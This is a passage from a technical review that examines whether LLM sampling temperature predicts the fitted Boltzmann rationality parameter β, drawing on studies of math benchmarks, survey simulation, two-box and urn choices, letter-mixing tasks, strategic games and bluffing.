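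### Temperature with and without extended reasoning

Salah and Muneer argue that extended reasoning makes temperature more important. They tested Grok-4.1, an xAI model whose reasoning users can turn on or off, on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems from AMO-Bench. They used two prompts, one asking for a step-by-step solution, and sampled one response per problem in each setting.

| τ | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Ratio |
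|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 78 | 42 of 78 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 6 of 78 | 44 of 78 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 78 | 43 of 78 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 3 of 78 | 43 of 78 | 14.3 |

The ratio rose from 6.0 to 14.3 because the model without reasoning got three problems right instead of seven, while the number of correct answers with reasoning hardly changed. They emphasize this increase and conclude that reasoning benefits from the exploration that a high temperature brings, but a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time if temperature made no difference.

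Their finding about prompts is also weakly supported. With reasoning on, the plain prompt did best at τ = 0.4 and 0.7, with 23 of 39 problems correct, and the step-by-step prompt did best at τ = 1, also with 23. The lowest score for either prompt was 20. That three-problem gap is about one standard error (8 percentage points) for a score on 39 problems with one attempt each. Reliably detecting a rise from 55% to 60% would take about 1,500 independent responses at each temperature.

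Grading affected measured accuracy more than temperature did in this study. Checking the responses by hand raised overall accuracy from 22–24% to 29–32%, while accuracy at the best and worst temperatures differed by less than 3 points. The study is best read as weak evidence that average accuracy changes little with temperature when a model reasons at length, which would fit the earlier example of self-correction but doesn't establish it.

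Survey questions can be used to study how answers vary when none is correct. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models play American survey respondents with given characteristics, such as age and sex. Each simulated person answered 100 questions from the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. Kumagae and Kaneko then compared the simulated people's complete sets of answers with those of real respondents.

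One measure, the off-support ratio, shows how unusual the simulated people are. It is the 95th percentile of the distances from each simulated person to the most similar real one, divided by the same figure for real people compared with each other. A second sample of real people scores about 1. A higher score means that some simulated people combine answers in ways that real people rarely do, while a low score can mean that the simulated people cluster around typical profiles.

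Heating raised the ratio in three models. For Qwen3.5-9B on the World Values Survey, it went from 0.81 at τ = 0.1 to 1.09 at τ = 1.5. In the other three it barely moved, and for Llama 3.3 70B it only went from 0.71 to 0.72. Two of the models also let the experimenters change how much they reason before answering:

| Model and survey | Default settings | τ lowered from 1 to 0.1 | Highest reasoning effort |
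|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, World Values Survey | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, election studies | 1.189 | 1.136 | 1.020 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, World Values Survey | 1.003 | 0.970 | 0.902 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, election studies | 1.163 | 1.161 | 1.060 |

By default, GPT-5.4 nano does not reason and GPT-OSS 20B reasons at low effort. In all four cases, more reasoning lowered the ratio further than a tenfold cut in temperature did. Someone who read the ratio as a measure of randomness would conclude that reasoning made these models less random, even though τ stayed the same. The ratio is not an estimate of β, though, because nobody knows the simulated people's utilities, and more reasoning may also have changed which answers the models favored.

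Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance in the other direction, from real people to the most similar simulated ones. All six models did worse than a second sample of real people, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved each model's score by at most 0.033. The extra randomness mostly created unusual simulated people without bringing the simulated population closer to the real people it had missed. At τ = 1.5, nearly 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were also unreadable and therefore lost from the data.

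Kumagae and Kaneko varied temperature and reasoning effort separately. An experiment that varied both together, with many samples per question, could show whether temperature affects a model's answers less when the model reasons for longer.

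## Whether the fitted parameter follows decoding temperature

Accuracy curves can contradict the proxy claim, but testing its second premise, that β is proportional to 1/τ, requires estimating β at several temperatures. If the premise holds, halving τ should double the estimate. Two 2026 studies fitted β this way, and a third kept τ fixed while switching reasoning on and off.

### How analysts fit β

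An analyst starts with a set of observed choices and a utility for every option. For any candidate β, the Boltzmann rule gives each observed choice a probability. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set. Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes this as large as possible. In logarithms, the quantity to maximize is

Σ over choices of [ β × U(chosen) − log Σ exp(β × U(j)) ]

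where the inner sum runs over the options on offer. At the maximum, the average utility of the options the model chose equals the average that the rule predicts. If there are always two options and the better one is worth one more unit, the fitted β is just the log-odds of choosing it:

| Better option chosen, out of 300 | Fitted β |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0 |
| 240 | 1.39 |
| 298 | 5.00 |
| 299 | 5.70 |
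| 300 | infinite |

With one mistake in 300 choices, the fitted β is 5.7, and with none it is infinite. Estimates are therefore least precise at low temperatures, where models tend to make the fewest mistakes and where β should rise fastest if it is proportional to 1/τ.

A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that describes which values of β the analyst found plausible beforehand. This gives a new distribution over β, which analysts usually summarize by its median and an interval. The prior keeps the estimate finite even if the model always picks the best option, but it also pulls extreme estimates towards the prior's center.

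Either method can miss a true 1/τ relationship if the analyst fits one β to questions that differ in ways the utilities leave out. Suppose the better option is always worth one unit more than the other, but the wording makes some questions easier. At τ = 1, the log-odds of the better option are 3 on half of the questions and 1 on the other half. Halving τ doubles these to 6 and 2, as the softmax formula requires. Overall, the model picks the better option 84.2% of the time at τ = 1 and 93.9% at τ = 1/2, so the fitted β rises from 1.67 to 2.74, a factor of 1.64 instead of 2.

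### The two-box task

Huang and colleagues fitted β to the choices of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt described two boxes of red and blue balls, the chance that each box had been selected, and the color of one ball drawn from the selected box. The model had to say which box had been selected. They told it to show brief calculations before answering, but it is not a reasoning model, and the calculations in the published example fill only a few lines.

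The task suits the purpose because the expected utility of both answers can be calculated in advance. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each box is the right one, and the experimenters assigned a utility of 1 to the right box and −1 to the wrong one. They ran 400 versions of the problem 20 times each at three temperatures. The last column below gives the error rate that each β implies when one box has a 60% chance of being the right one.

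| τ | Fitted β | Picks the less likely box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0% |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 8.93 | 2.7% |

β rose as τ fell, as the proxy claim predicts, but halving τ from 1 to 0.5 multiplied β by 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling would have given a β of 17.86 and an error rate of 0.08%, about a sixth of the fitted rate.

The estimates are too imprecise to settle which factor is right. The appendix lists the regression coefficients on twice the scale, as 26.49 with a standard error of 10.23 and 17.86 with a standard error of 5.44. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.9, which includes both a doubling and no change. This interval is rough because the experimenters added a mirror image of every observation, which contributes no information but makes the standard errors look smaller. They also treated each set of 20 responses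 as a single observation, which makes the standard errors look larger. The paper's significance tests compare each coefficient with zero, so they show that the model responded to the probabilities, but not that β differed between temperatures.

The infinite value at τ = 0 is also weaker support than it looks. Greedy decoding makes a model consistent, but β is infinite only if the consistent answer is also the better one. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample from their other experiment, on multiple-choice mathematics. When asked for the ratio in which to mix two alloys, the same model chose an incorrect option in 19 of 20 responses at τ = 0, so an analyst who gave the correct option more utility would fit a negative β. The two-box task gave an infinite β because the model's most likely reasoning led to the more likely box.

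It is also unclear whether temperature affected the model's calculations or its final choice. In the published example, the model calculates probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and then names the more likely box. If most responses were like this, the errors at τ = 1 probably came from calculation mistakes, and β measured how reliably the model did arithmetic more than how consistently it chose the better option.

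### Insurance claims and urns

Helzner ran a larger study, with two models and two tasks. In one task, the model chose which of several insurance claims to forward for investigation. In the other, it chose between gambles that paid from $0 to $3, based on urns whose contents were sometimes partly unknown. Each task had 100 problems, and each problem offered two to four options from a pool of 30. Helzner presented each problem in three different orders, which gave 300 choices for every combination of model, task and temperature.

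The study estimated the models' beliefs and utilities together with β, because nobody knows how likely the models thought each outcome was or how much they valued it. The language model first wrote a short assessment of every claim or gamble. Software turned each assessment into 32 numbers, and the statistical model converted these into beliefs about the outcomes. Helzner set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, because otherwise β would have no fixed scale.

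The statistical model had 32 parameters for only 30 items, so it could fit almost any pattern of beliefs, and only the prior penalized strange ones. The fitted β therefore mostly describes how consistently the choices followed some ranking of the items, whether or not that ranking was sensible.

The slope in the next table is the change in β per unit of τ, taken from a straight line fitted to the β estimates at five temperatures. The temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

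| Model and task | Slope | 90% interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

For GPT-4o, β fell as τ rose in both tasks, so the trend is unlikely to be a quirk of the insurance claims. It also survived three changes to the prior. But a negative slope only confirms the direction, and almost any process that adds noise at higher temperatures would produce one. The estimates at each temperature are more informative. For GPT-4o on the urns, they were:

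| τ | Fitted β | 90% interval | If β were 84/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 120 |
| 1 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 56 |

The formula works acceptably at τ = 0.7 and above but fails below that, where β hardly changes. Between τ = 0.3 and τ = 1.5, β should have fallen to a fifth of its value, but it only halved. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of β at τ = 0.3 to β at τ = 1.5 is roughly 1.2 to 3.6, so a factor of 5 is implausible.

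One likely reason for the plateau is noise that temperature doesn't control. For example, if the choices depend on the order of the options, no single ranking can explain them all, even at τ = 0. If this fixed noise is independent of the sampling noise, their variances add, and a curve matched to the estimates at τ = 0 and τ = 1.5 gives 103, 83 and 69 at the three temperatures in between, all well inside the intervals. The data are therefore compatible with a fixed amount of inconsistency plus sampling noise that grows in proportion to τ. But to predict β at a new temperature, an analyst would need to know both amounts, and can't work out either from the decoding setting.

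The prior may also contribute to the plateau. For the urns, it put 90% of its weight between about 10 and 124, which makes an estimate of 280 hard to reach. It is probably not the main cause, because a wider prior changed the slope only modestly, and the slope stayed between −36.8 and −44.8 across all the priors.

GPT-4o also wrote new assessments at each temperature, so a higher τ may have made the assessments worse, the choices noisier, or both. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, an earlier report on subjective expected utility (SEU) in GPT-4o's insurance choices, notes that the design can't separate these possibilities.

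### Why the result for Claude is weak

For Claude on the insurance task, the fitted β was 70.5, 52.6, 73.2, 70.6 and 55.5 as τ rose from 0 to 1, with no visible trend. Helzner calculated that β would have to fall by about 36 per unit of τ, roughly halving between τ = 0 and τ = 1, for the study to detect the decline with a 95% probability of a negative slope. The study would therefore probably have missed a decline as steep as GPT-4o's 24.6. The comparison between the models is also inconclusive, with an 82% probability that GPT-4o's slope on this task is steeper.

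*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), a companion report on Claude's insurance choices, gives another reason for caution. It simulated 20 data sets with known values of β and tried to recover those values. The estimates were too high by 26% on average, compared with the report's own limit of about 10%, and the typical error was 52%, compared with a limit of about 25%. The report also calls the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its printed configuration names a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so it isn't certain which model made the choices.

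Although the evidence about a modest decline in β is weak, the estimates are still good evidence against a large one. If β were proportional to 1/τ, it would have fallen to a fifth of its value between τ = 0.2 and τ = 1. The estimates at those temperatures were 52.6 and 55.5, and their intervals make a fivefold drop unlikely. As with GPT-4o, fixed inconsistency could hide the effect of temperature on sampling, but whether or not it did, τ was a poor predictor of the fitted β.

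GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are models from 2024, and neither reasoned at length in this study. They wrote short assessments in separate calls before making the choice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how β would respond to temperature in a current reasoning model.

### Single-letter answers at several temperatures

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer models, some of them with reasoning both on and off. In one of the two tasks, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise, for example J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. The probabilities ranged from 1/100 to 99/100. Each prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters and their order.

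Three open-weight models answered immediately, with reasoning off, at several temperatures. Foster did not fit β, but the published percentages are enough to calculate it. The values in the table assume that the more likely letter has one unit more utility than the other, and they exclude prompts with equal probabilities. A model that followed the instructions exactly would pick the less likely letter 17.3% of the time, which gives a β of 1.56, so a higher β is not better here.

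| τ | Qwen3.8 27B picks less likely letter | β | If β were 1.76/τ | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picks less likely letter | β | If β were 0.50/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 4.12 | 7.03 | 36.6% | 0.55 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 2.73 | 3.52 | 36.1% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 11.4% | 2.05 | 2.34 | 37.6% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 14.7% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 37.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 19.8% | 1.40 | 1.41 | not tested in full | | |

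For Qwen, β follows the formula closely near τ = 1 but rises more slowly than the formula predicts as τ falls further, so halving τ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies β by 1.56. For Nemotron, a fourfold change in τ hardly changes β. The third model, Gemma 4 31B, never picked the less likely letter in 23,040 answers at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, so its β is infinite at every temperature tested.

This happens even though the softmax formula applies directly to single-token answers, because the fit combines prompts on which the models behave differently. Nemotron favored whichever letter the instruction named first, whatever its probability. At τ = 1, it picked the less likely letter 65% of the time when the instruction gave that letter's probability first, and 11% of the time when it gave the likelier letter's probability first. Lowering the temperature strengthens this preference, so errors become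 more common in the first case and rarer in the second, leaving the average unchanged.

Raising the decoding temperature made answers to a single prompt more variable, as the formula suggests. Foster's other task was a game with 216 versions of the prompt. Qwen gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 122 of them at τ = 0.25, but on only two at τ = 1.25. For Nemotron the number fell from 75 at τ = 0.25 to none at τ = 1, and for Gemma from 201 at τ = 0.25 to 152 at τ = 1.5. Temperature did not, however, control how reliably the model chose the better option across prompts.

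### Switching reasoning on

If τ determined β, a model should have the same β with and without reasoning at a given temperature. Foster kept τ at 1 and compared the two modes in all three open-weight models, using the same weights for both modes of each model.

The largest change came from Nemotron in the task with stated probabilities. It picked the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. The β calculated above would rise from 0.50 to 4.41. Much of this rise probably comes from the loss of a bias rather than a reduction in noise, because Nemotron's immediate answers followed the named letter at every temperature. Qwen had no such strong bias on these prompts, and its share of less likely letters fell from 14.7% to zero. Gemma's share was zero in both modes.

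Three newer commercial models, which Foster tested only with reasoning, were just as predictable. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers.

A keyword search suggested that the reasoning in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's described the result of an imagined random draw. These imagined draws nearly always favored the likelier letter. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned real random numbers, Nemotron picked the less likely letter 667 times in 3,840, where exact compliance would give 666. At the same decoding temperature, it picked that letter 1,450 times without reasoning and 46 times when it reasoned without the tool.

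The game, a version of matching pennies, gives a similar comparison with actual payoffs. One player does better when the two choices match, and the other does better when they differ. Each cell shows Row's prize, then Column's, where u is a base prize and k is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k × u, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

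In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time for every k, because this keeps Column indifferent. The models' choices instead depended on their own prize. If Row expects Column to play Left and Right equally often, Top is worth 3u more than Bottom at k = 8. Most of the Qwen replies that Foster read for the Row role assumed this even split. The payoff difference cancels when one compares β between the two modes, as long as reasoning doesn't change the assumption about how Column plays.

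| Model as Row, k = 8, τ = 1 | Plays Top, immediate answer | Plays Top after reasoning | β multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3% | 99.4% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.2% | 99.7% | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.4% | 96.9% | 15.9 |

Reasoning probably changed those expectations in some replies, in which case part of the increase comes from the utilities. Choices depend only on the product of β and the utility gap, so these data can't show how much of the increase comes from each. They do show that the product can grow by a factor of 8 or 16 without any change in τ.

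A single β also fails to describe the immediate answers at τ = 1. Under the same assumption about Column, Top is worth only u more than Bottom at k = 4, so the log-odds should triple between k = 4 and k = 8. Qwen played Top 65.2% of the time at k = 4 and 65.3% at k = 8. Gemma's rate rose from 55.8% to 97.2%, which multiplies the log-odds by about 15.

### Ties

At k = 2, the game is symmetric and its payoffs favor neither Top nor Bottom, so a Boltzmann chooser would split evenly between them at any β. After reasoning, Gemma as Row took the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

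Because Foster listed each action first equally often, these models played Top about half the time overall. That total matches the even split that the Boltzmann rule predicts, even though almost every choice was predictable from the prompt.

Nemotron became this predictable when it reasoned. Answering immediately at a base prize of $100, it chose the first-listed action only about 55% of the time. With reasoning on, 96.5% of its replies to the same prompts used the word "arbitrary" or a variant. The model treated the payoffs as giving no reason to prefer either action, but it still chose the same way nearly every time.

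The Boltzmann rule could include a utility bonus for the option listed first. To explain 1,438 choices out of 1,440, the bonus times β would have to be about 6.6, compared with about 0.2 for the immediate answers. Either the bonus or β must then have changed by a factor of more than 30 while τ stayed at 1.

A different problem arises when a model sees its own earlier choices, because the fit treats choices as independent. In one part of the study, each model made ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous ones. When told to pick each letter with probability 1/2, Gemma chose each one exactly five times in every one of its 48 sequences. It mostly alternated between the letters, so each choice was easy to predict from the last, even though the even split looks like a β of zero.

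### The missing experiment

None of these three studies fitted β at several temperatures in a model that reasons at length. Foster varied temperature for immediate answers but ran the main reasoning tests only at τ = 1. A small additional run at τ = 0 collected one reply per prompt, so it can't measure how much replies to the same prompt vary.

Such an experiment would be practical only on questions where the model still divides its answers, because reasoning models can otherwise be too consistent for β to be measured. Qwen never picked the less likely letter in its 3,840 reasoned answers. With 95% confidence, its true rate of doing so was below about 0.08%, which puts β above roughly 7.2 but sets no upper limit. If β were exactly 7.2 at τ = 1, then under the proxy claim it would be 14.4 at τ = 0.5, and Qwen would pick the less likely letter about once in 1.8 million answers. With a 60/40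 split at τ = 1, a few hundred answers at each temperature would be enough to distinguish a doubling of β from no change.

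## Why the fitted parameter changes from task to task

Published estimates of a model's β vary widely between tasks, even at the same decoding temperature. GPT-4o-mini, for example, has a fitted β of 1.11 in a bluffing game and of no more than 0.002 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with τ = 1 in both. If a model had the same constant c in every task, as the third premise of the proxy claim states, its β should be the same in both games. Units explain some differences of this kind, but many arise because the utilities the analyst assumed differ from the ones that guide the model's choices.

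### Units and stakes

Because choices determine only the product of β and a difference in utility, the same choices give β = 0.5 if utility is measured in dollars and β = 0.005 if it is measured in cents. A β from a game scored in points therefore can't be compared directly with one from a quiz scored 0 or 1.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun normalize each β by multiplying it by the average difference in utility between the best and worst options in a decision, so the result no longer depends on the unit of utility. For GPT-4o-mini, this changes β from 1.11 to 3.80.

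However, the range can depend on options that barely affect the model's choices. For example, a model with β = 2 that chooses between options worth 10 and 9 picks the better one 88% of the time, and its normalized β is also 2. If a third option worth 0 is added, the model almost never picks it and otherwise chooses as before, but the range rises from 1 to 10 and the normalized β rises from 2 to 20.

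Normalizing also does not settle how choices respond when the stakes really change. If every prize becomes ten times as large, a chooser with a constant β has log-odds ten times as large and makes far fewer mistakes. A chooser with a constant normalized β makes as many mistakes as before, so its unnormalized β falls to a tenth of its previous value. Both follow the Boltzmann rule within each task, so determining which one a real agent resembles requires data.

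Researchers who study people have also met this problem. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The effects of payoff magnitude and heterogeneity on behavior...*, tested whether play changes with payoff size as a constant β predicts, and found little support for that prediction. Wilcox (2011), in *"Stochastically more risk averse"*, builds rescaling into the choice rule by dividing each difference in utility by the range of utilities in the choice at hand. An unstable β is therefore not unique to language models and isn't evidence that they are less rational than people, but it does make it harder to maintain that a decoding setting fixes β.

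### Thirteen games at one temperature

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted a version of quantal response to the choices of 22 language models in 13 games, each played 30 times. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), reports that they set τ to 1 for every model.

In their version, players reason to different depths. A player at level 0 picks at random. A player at level k assumes that opponents are at lower levels, works out the expected payoffs, and chooses with β = γ × k. For each model and game, the fit gives the average level and γ, the precision per level.

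One competitive game came in three sizes. The high-stakes version doubles every payoff except the 8s, which become 15s. In the low-stakes version, payoffs are a fifth to a third of their normal size. For four of the models, the fitted γ was:

| Model | Low stakes | Normal stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.08 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 1.32 | 1.48 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.12 | 1.47 | 0.57 |
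| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.41 | 1.46 | 0.59 |

If the models' choices had not depended on the stakes, γ would have roughly halved between normal and high stakes. It fell a little more than that in all four models. The average level, which also affects β, changed for some of them, but Gemini's stayed at 1.20, so its average β fell to 39% of its earlier value. As in the human experiments, larger payoffs did not bring the extra precision that a constant β implies. The low-stakes estimates follow no common pattern, and 30 plays are too few to draw much from any single estimate.

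Units can't explain the largest differences, because changing the unit rescales γ but leaves a γ of zero at zero. For GLM-4, a small open model, γ is 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games and 38.8 in the other. That game is a signaling game with payoffs from 0 to 6, a range similar to that of several other games.

These zeros also mean that the data can't determine the average level, because players at every level choose at random when γ = 0. The paper nevertheless gives GLM-4 average levels between 0.17 and 1.49 in those 12 games. Some other figures are inconsistent with each other. For o1 in the prisoner's dilemma, an average level of 0.143 would put 87% of players at level 0, so no action could have a predicted probability above 57%. But the reported likelihood implies that the fit gave about 98% probability to what the model did. Individual values in these tables therefore deserve little weight.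 Jia and colleagues warn that γ can depend on context and on the scale of the payoffs, and they use the average level, not γ, as their main measure of strategic ability.

### When the analyst has the wrong utilities

Suppose a model's choices are completely predictable, but it ranks the options differently from the analyst. Across many pairs of options with the same utility gap by the analyst's measure, the model picks the option the analyst ranks higher 80% of the time. The fitted β × gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. The fitted value would be the same for a model that shares the analyst's ranking but randomly picks the lower-ranked option 20% of the time.

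Lowering the sampling temperature τ would distinguish the two models. If the model that slips answers in a single token, halving τ doubles its β × gap to 2.77. The predictable model already picks its top-ranked option every time, so lowering τ cannot change its β.

Most models would be somewhere in between. In the next table, the model's log-odds of picking its preferred option are 6/τ, as the proxy claim requires, but the analyst misidentifies the preferred option in 20% of the pairs.

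| τ | Picks the option it prefers | Picks the option the analyst ranks higher | Fitted β × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.8% | 69.1% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | about 100% | 80.0% | 1.39 |

Cutting τ to an eighth of its value multiplies the model's own log-odds by eight, but the fitted value less than doubles. This can also produce a plateau like the one in the GPT-4o estimates. The ceiling on the fitted value depends only on how often the model and the analyst disagree, which is likely to vary between tasks. If the model's choices involve no randomness, 95% agreement gives a β × gap of 2.94 and 60% agreement gives 0.41, a sevenfold difference in β.

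Helzner draws the same distinction when comparing two ways to judge a decision maker. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with an answer key if its beliefs and values differ from the ones the key is based on.

A change in one payoff can take β from infinity to zero. Three of the games in Jia and colleagues' study are versions of the stag hunt, in which each player either cooperates or plays safe. In the basic version, a player who cooperates gets 8 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A player who plays safe gets 7 if the other cooperates and 5 otherwise. If the analyst assumes that players expect their opponent to cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth 4 and playing safe is worth 6. A player who always picks the option with the better worst case plays safe every time, so the fitted β is infinite.

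The high-payoff version raises the reward for mutual cooperation from 8 to 20. The analyst now values cooperating at 10 and still values playing safe at 6. The worst cases haven't changed, so the cautious player still plays safe every time. The analyst now ranks that option lower, so the best-fitting non-negative β is zero.

Jia and colleagues report that o1 stated a worst-case rule in nearly all the reasoning they collected from it. Its fitted γ fell from 5.000 in the basic version to 0.047 in the high-payoff version. For o3-mini, which used the rule only some of the time, γ fell from 5.000 to 0.041. Worst-case reasoning would produce such drops, but so could other changes in how the models played.

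### The bluffing game and the prisoner's dilemma

The two very different estimates for GPT-4o-mini come from Pechon-Elkins and Chun, who had seven models play 1,855 games against each other and themselves, always at τ = 1. They later checked the results against the raw transcripts and published a corrected analysis.

In the bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and is told to claim a number at least that high. The higher claim earns three points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. A player who challenges a bluff takes four points from the bluffer, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses two points to the other player.

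In the prisoner's dilemma, the same models cooperated most of the time, and β came out at zero for every model with usable answers. An estimate of zero means that the options a model picked were worth no more on average, by the utilities assigned to them, than random picks would have been. A model can get this estimate without choosing randomly, as GPT-4o-mini did when it cooperated in 99.5% of rounds. Defecting earns more in any single round, but the models played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and in such a game it can be in a player's interest to keep cooperating. Normalizing doesn't help here, because zero times any range is zero.

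The utilities in the bluffing game were wrong in a more basic way. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that they kept a formula from the first version of their paper. It rewards players for the size of their claim and adds two points for a successful bluff, but the real game does neither. The formula also assumes that every model estimates the risk of a challenge by the same fixed rule, starting at 40%.

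They then tested whether β predicts anything. They took every decision in which a player held a 1, 2 or 3, fitted several rules to 70% of the games, and predicted whether the player would bluff in the other 30%. One rule was a constant bluff rate for each model, which ignores the payoffs and the secret number. The last two columns below show the geometric mean of the probabilities that each rule gave to the models' actual choices.

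| Model | β, whole game | Bluff rate with 1 to 3 | Constant bluff rate | Boltzmann rule with fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 10.9% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29.1% | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71.1% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63.0% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73.2% | 53.8% | 50.0% |

Refitting β only to decisions about whether to bluff with a low number reduced it to about zero for most of the models, so the Boltzmann rule did no better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. GPT-4o-mini has the highest β of the five models when the fit includes every claim, but its β is close to zero when the fit includes only these decisions.

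GPT-4o-mini's high β probably reflects a habit of honesty more than sensitivity to payoffs. The model is honest nearly all the time, but under the formula honesty has the higher payoff only when the player's number is high. At the starting risk of 40%, claiming 6 gets a player 3.2 with either a 5 or a 1, while an honest claim gets 5.24 with a 5 and 1.24 with a 1.

Claude Haiku's bluffing contradicts the formula in a different way. It bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. No positive β can reproduce that pattern, because under the formula the gain from bluffing shrinks as the number rises.

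More data would not have solved the problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players who followed the Boltzmann rule with these utilities, and the estimates were essentially unbiased from about 18 games onward. The study had over 100 games per model. They conclude that a fitted β summarizes how a model responds to one set of payoffs and shouldn't be read as a measure of the model's rationality.

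### Wording, temperature and empty answers

Even within the bluffing game, behavior could depend heavily on how the rules were worded. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku play against themselves with three descriptions of the same rules, in ten games each.

| Description | GPT-4o-mini bluffs | Claude Haiku bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| Formal description | 67.4% | 58.9% |
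| Payoffs only | 65.0% | 57.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the log-odds of bluffing rose from −2.5 with the original description to +0.7 with the formal one. If bluffing is worth more than honesty, the model's β was negative with the original description and positive with the formal one, even though τ and the payoffs were the same. The cause is uncertain because the descriptions differed in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two descriptions displayed the range of allowed claims each round.

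Claude Haiku also played ten games at each of four temperatures. It bluffed 57.0%, 64.5%, 49.5% and 55.4% of the time at τ = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with standard errors of about 5 points. These measurements are too imprecise to test the proxy claim that β is proportional to 1/τ. If the true bluffing rate at τ = 1 is 55.4%, the claim implies a rate of 67% at τ = 0.3. If the true rate is one standard error lower, at 50.5%, the claim implies only 52%. The observed 57.0% lies between the two. A test would need many more games, or questions on which the model prefers one option more strongly.

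The most serious errors affected the reasoning models. Each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of its 1,280 turns and in 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280. The software recorded each empty answer as a claim of 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded an empty answer as a defection, and Kimi gave an empty answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 turns. The first version of the paper gave Kimi a β of 1.10 in that game and described its defections as strategically timed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn both claims. In an auction they used as a control, the software replaced an empty answer with the theoretically optimal bid, a default even more favorable to the model.

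When a model loops and never answers, the analyst's decision to drop the missing answer or count it as wrong can distort β. In this paper, missing answers were recorded as choices that no model had made, and these looked more consistent than real choices. For the two models that the paper classes as reasoning models, only GPT-5-mini's estimate of zero in the prisoner's dilemma held after the correction.

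### A ceiling in place of an estimate

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) fitted β in a task where the model had to learn the utilities. The model chose between two planets 100 times, answering with a single letter, and was told after each choice whether it had found gold. In the first condition, both planets had gold 25% of the time. In the second, one had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played 200 runs per condition at each of four decoding settings, with τ from 0 to 2.

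The analysis assumed that a model keeps a running value for each planet. After each visit, the value of the chosen planet moves part of the way towards the result, and the model then makes a Boltzmann choice between the two values. The fit estimated both the learning rate and β, with β capped at 5.

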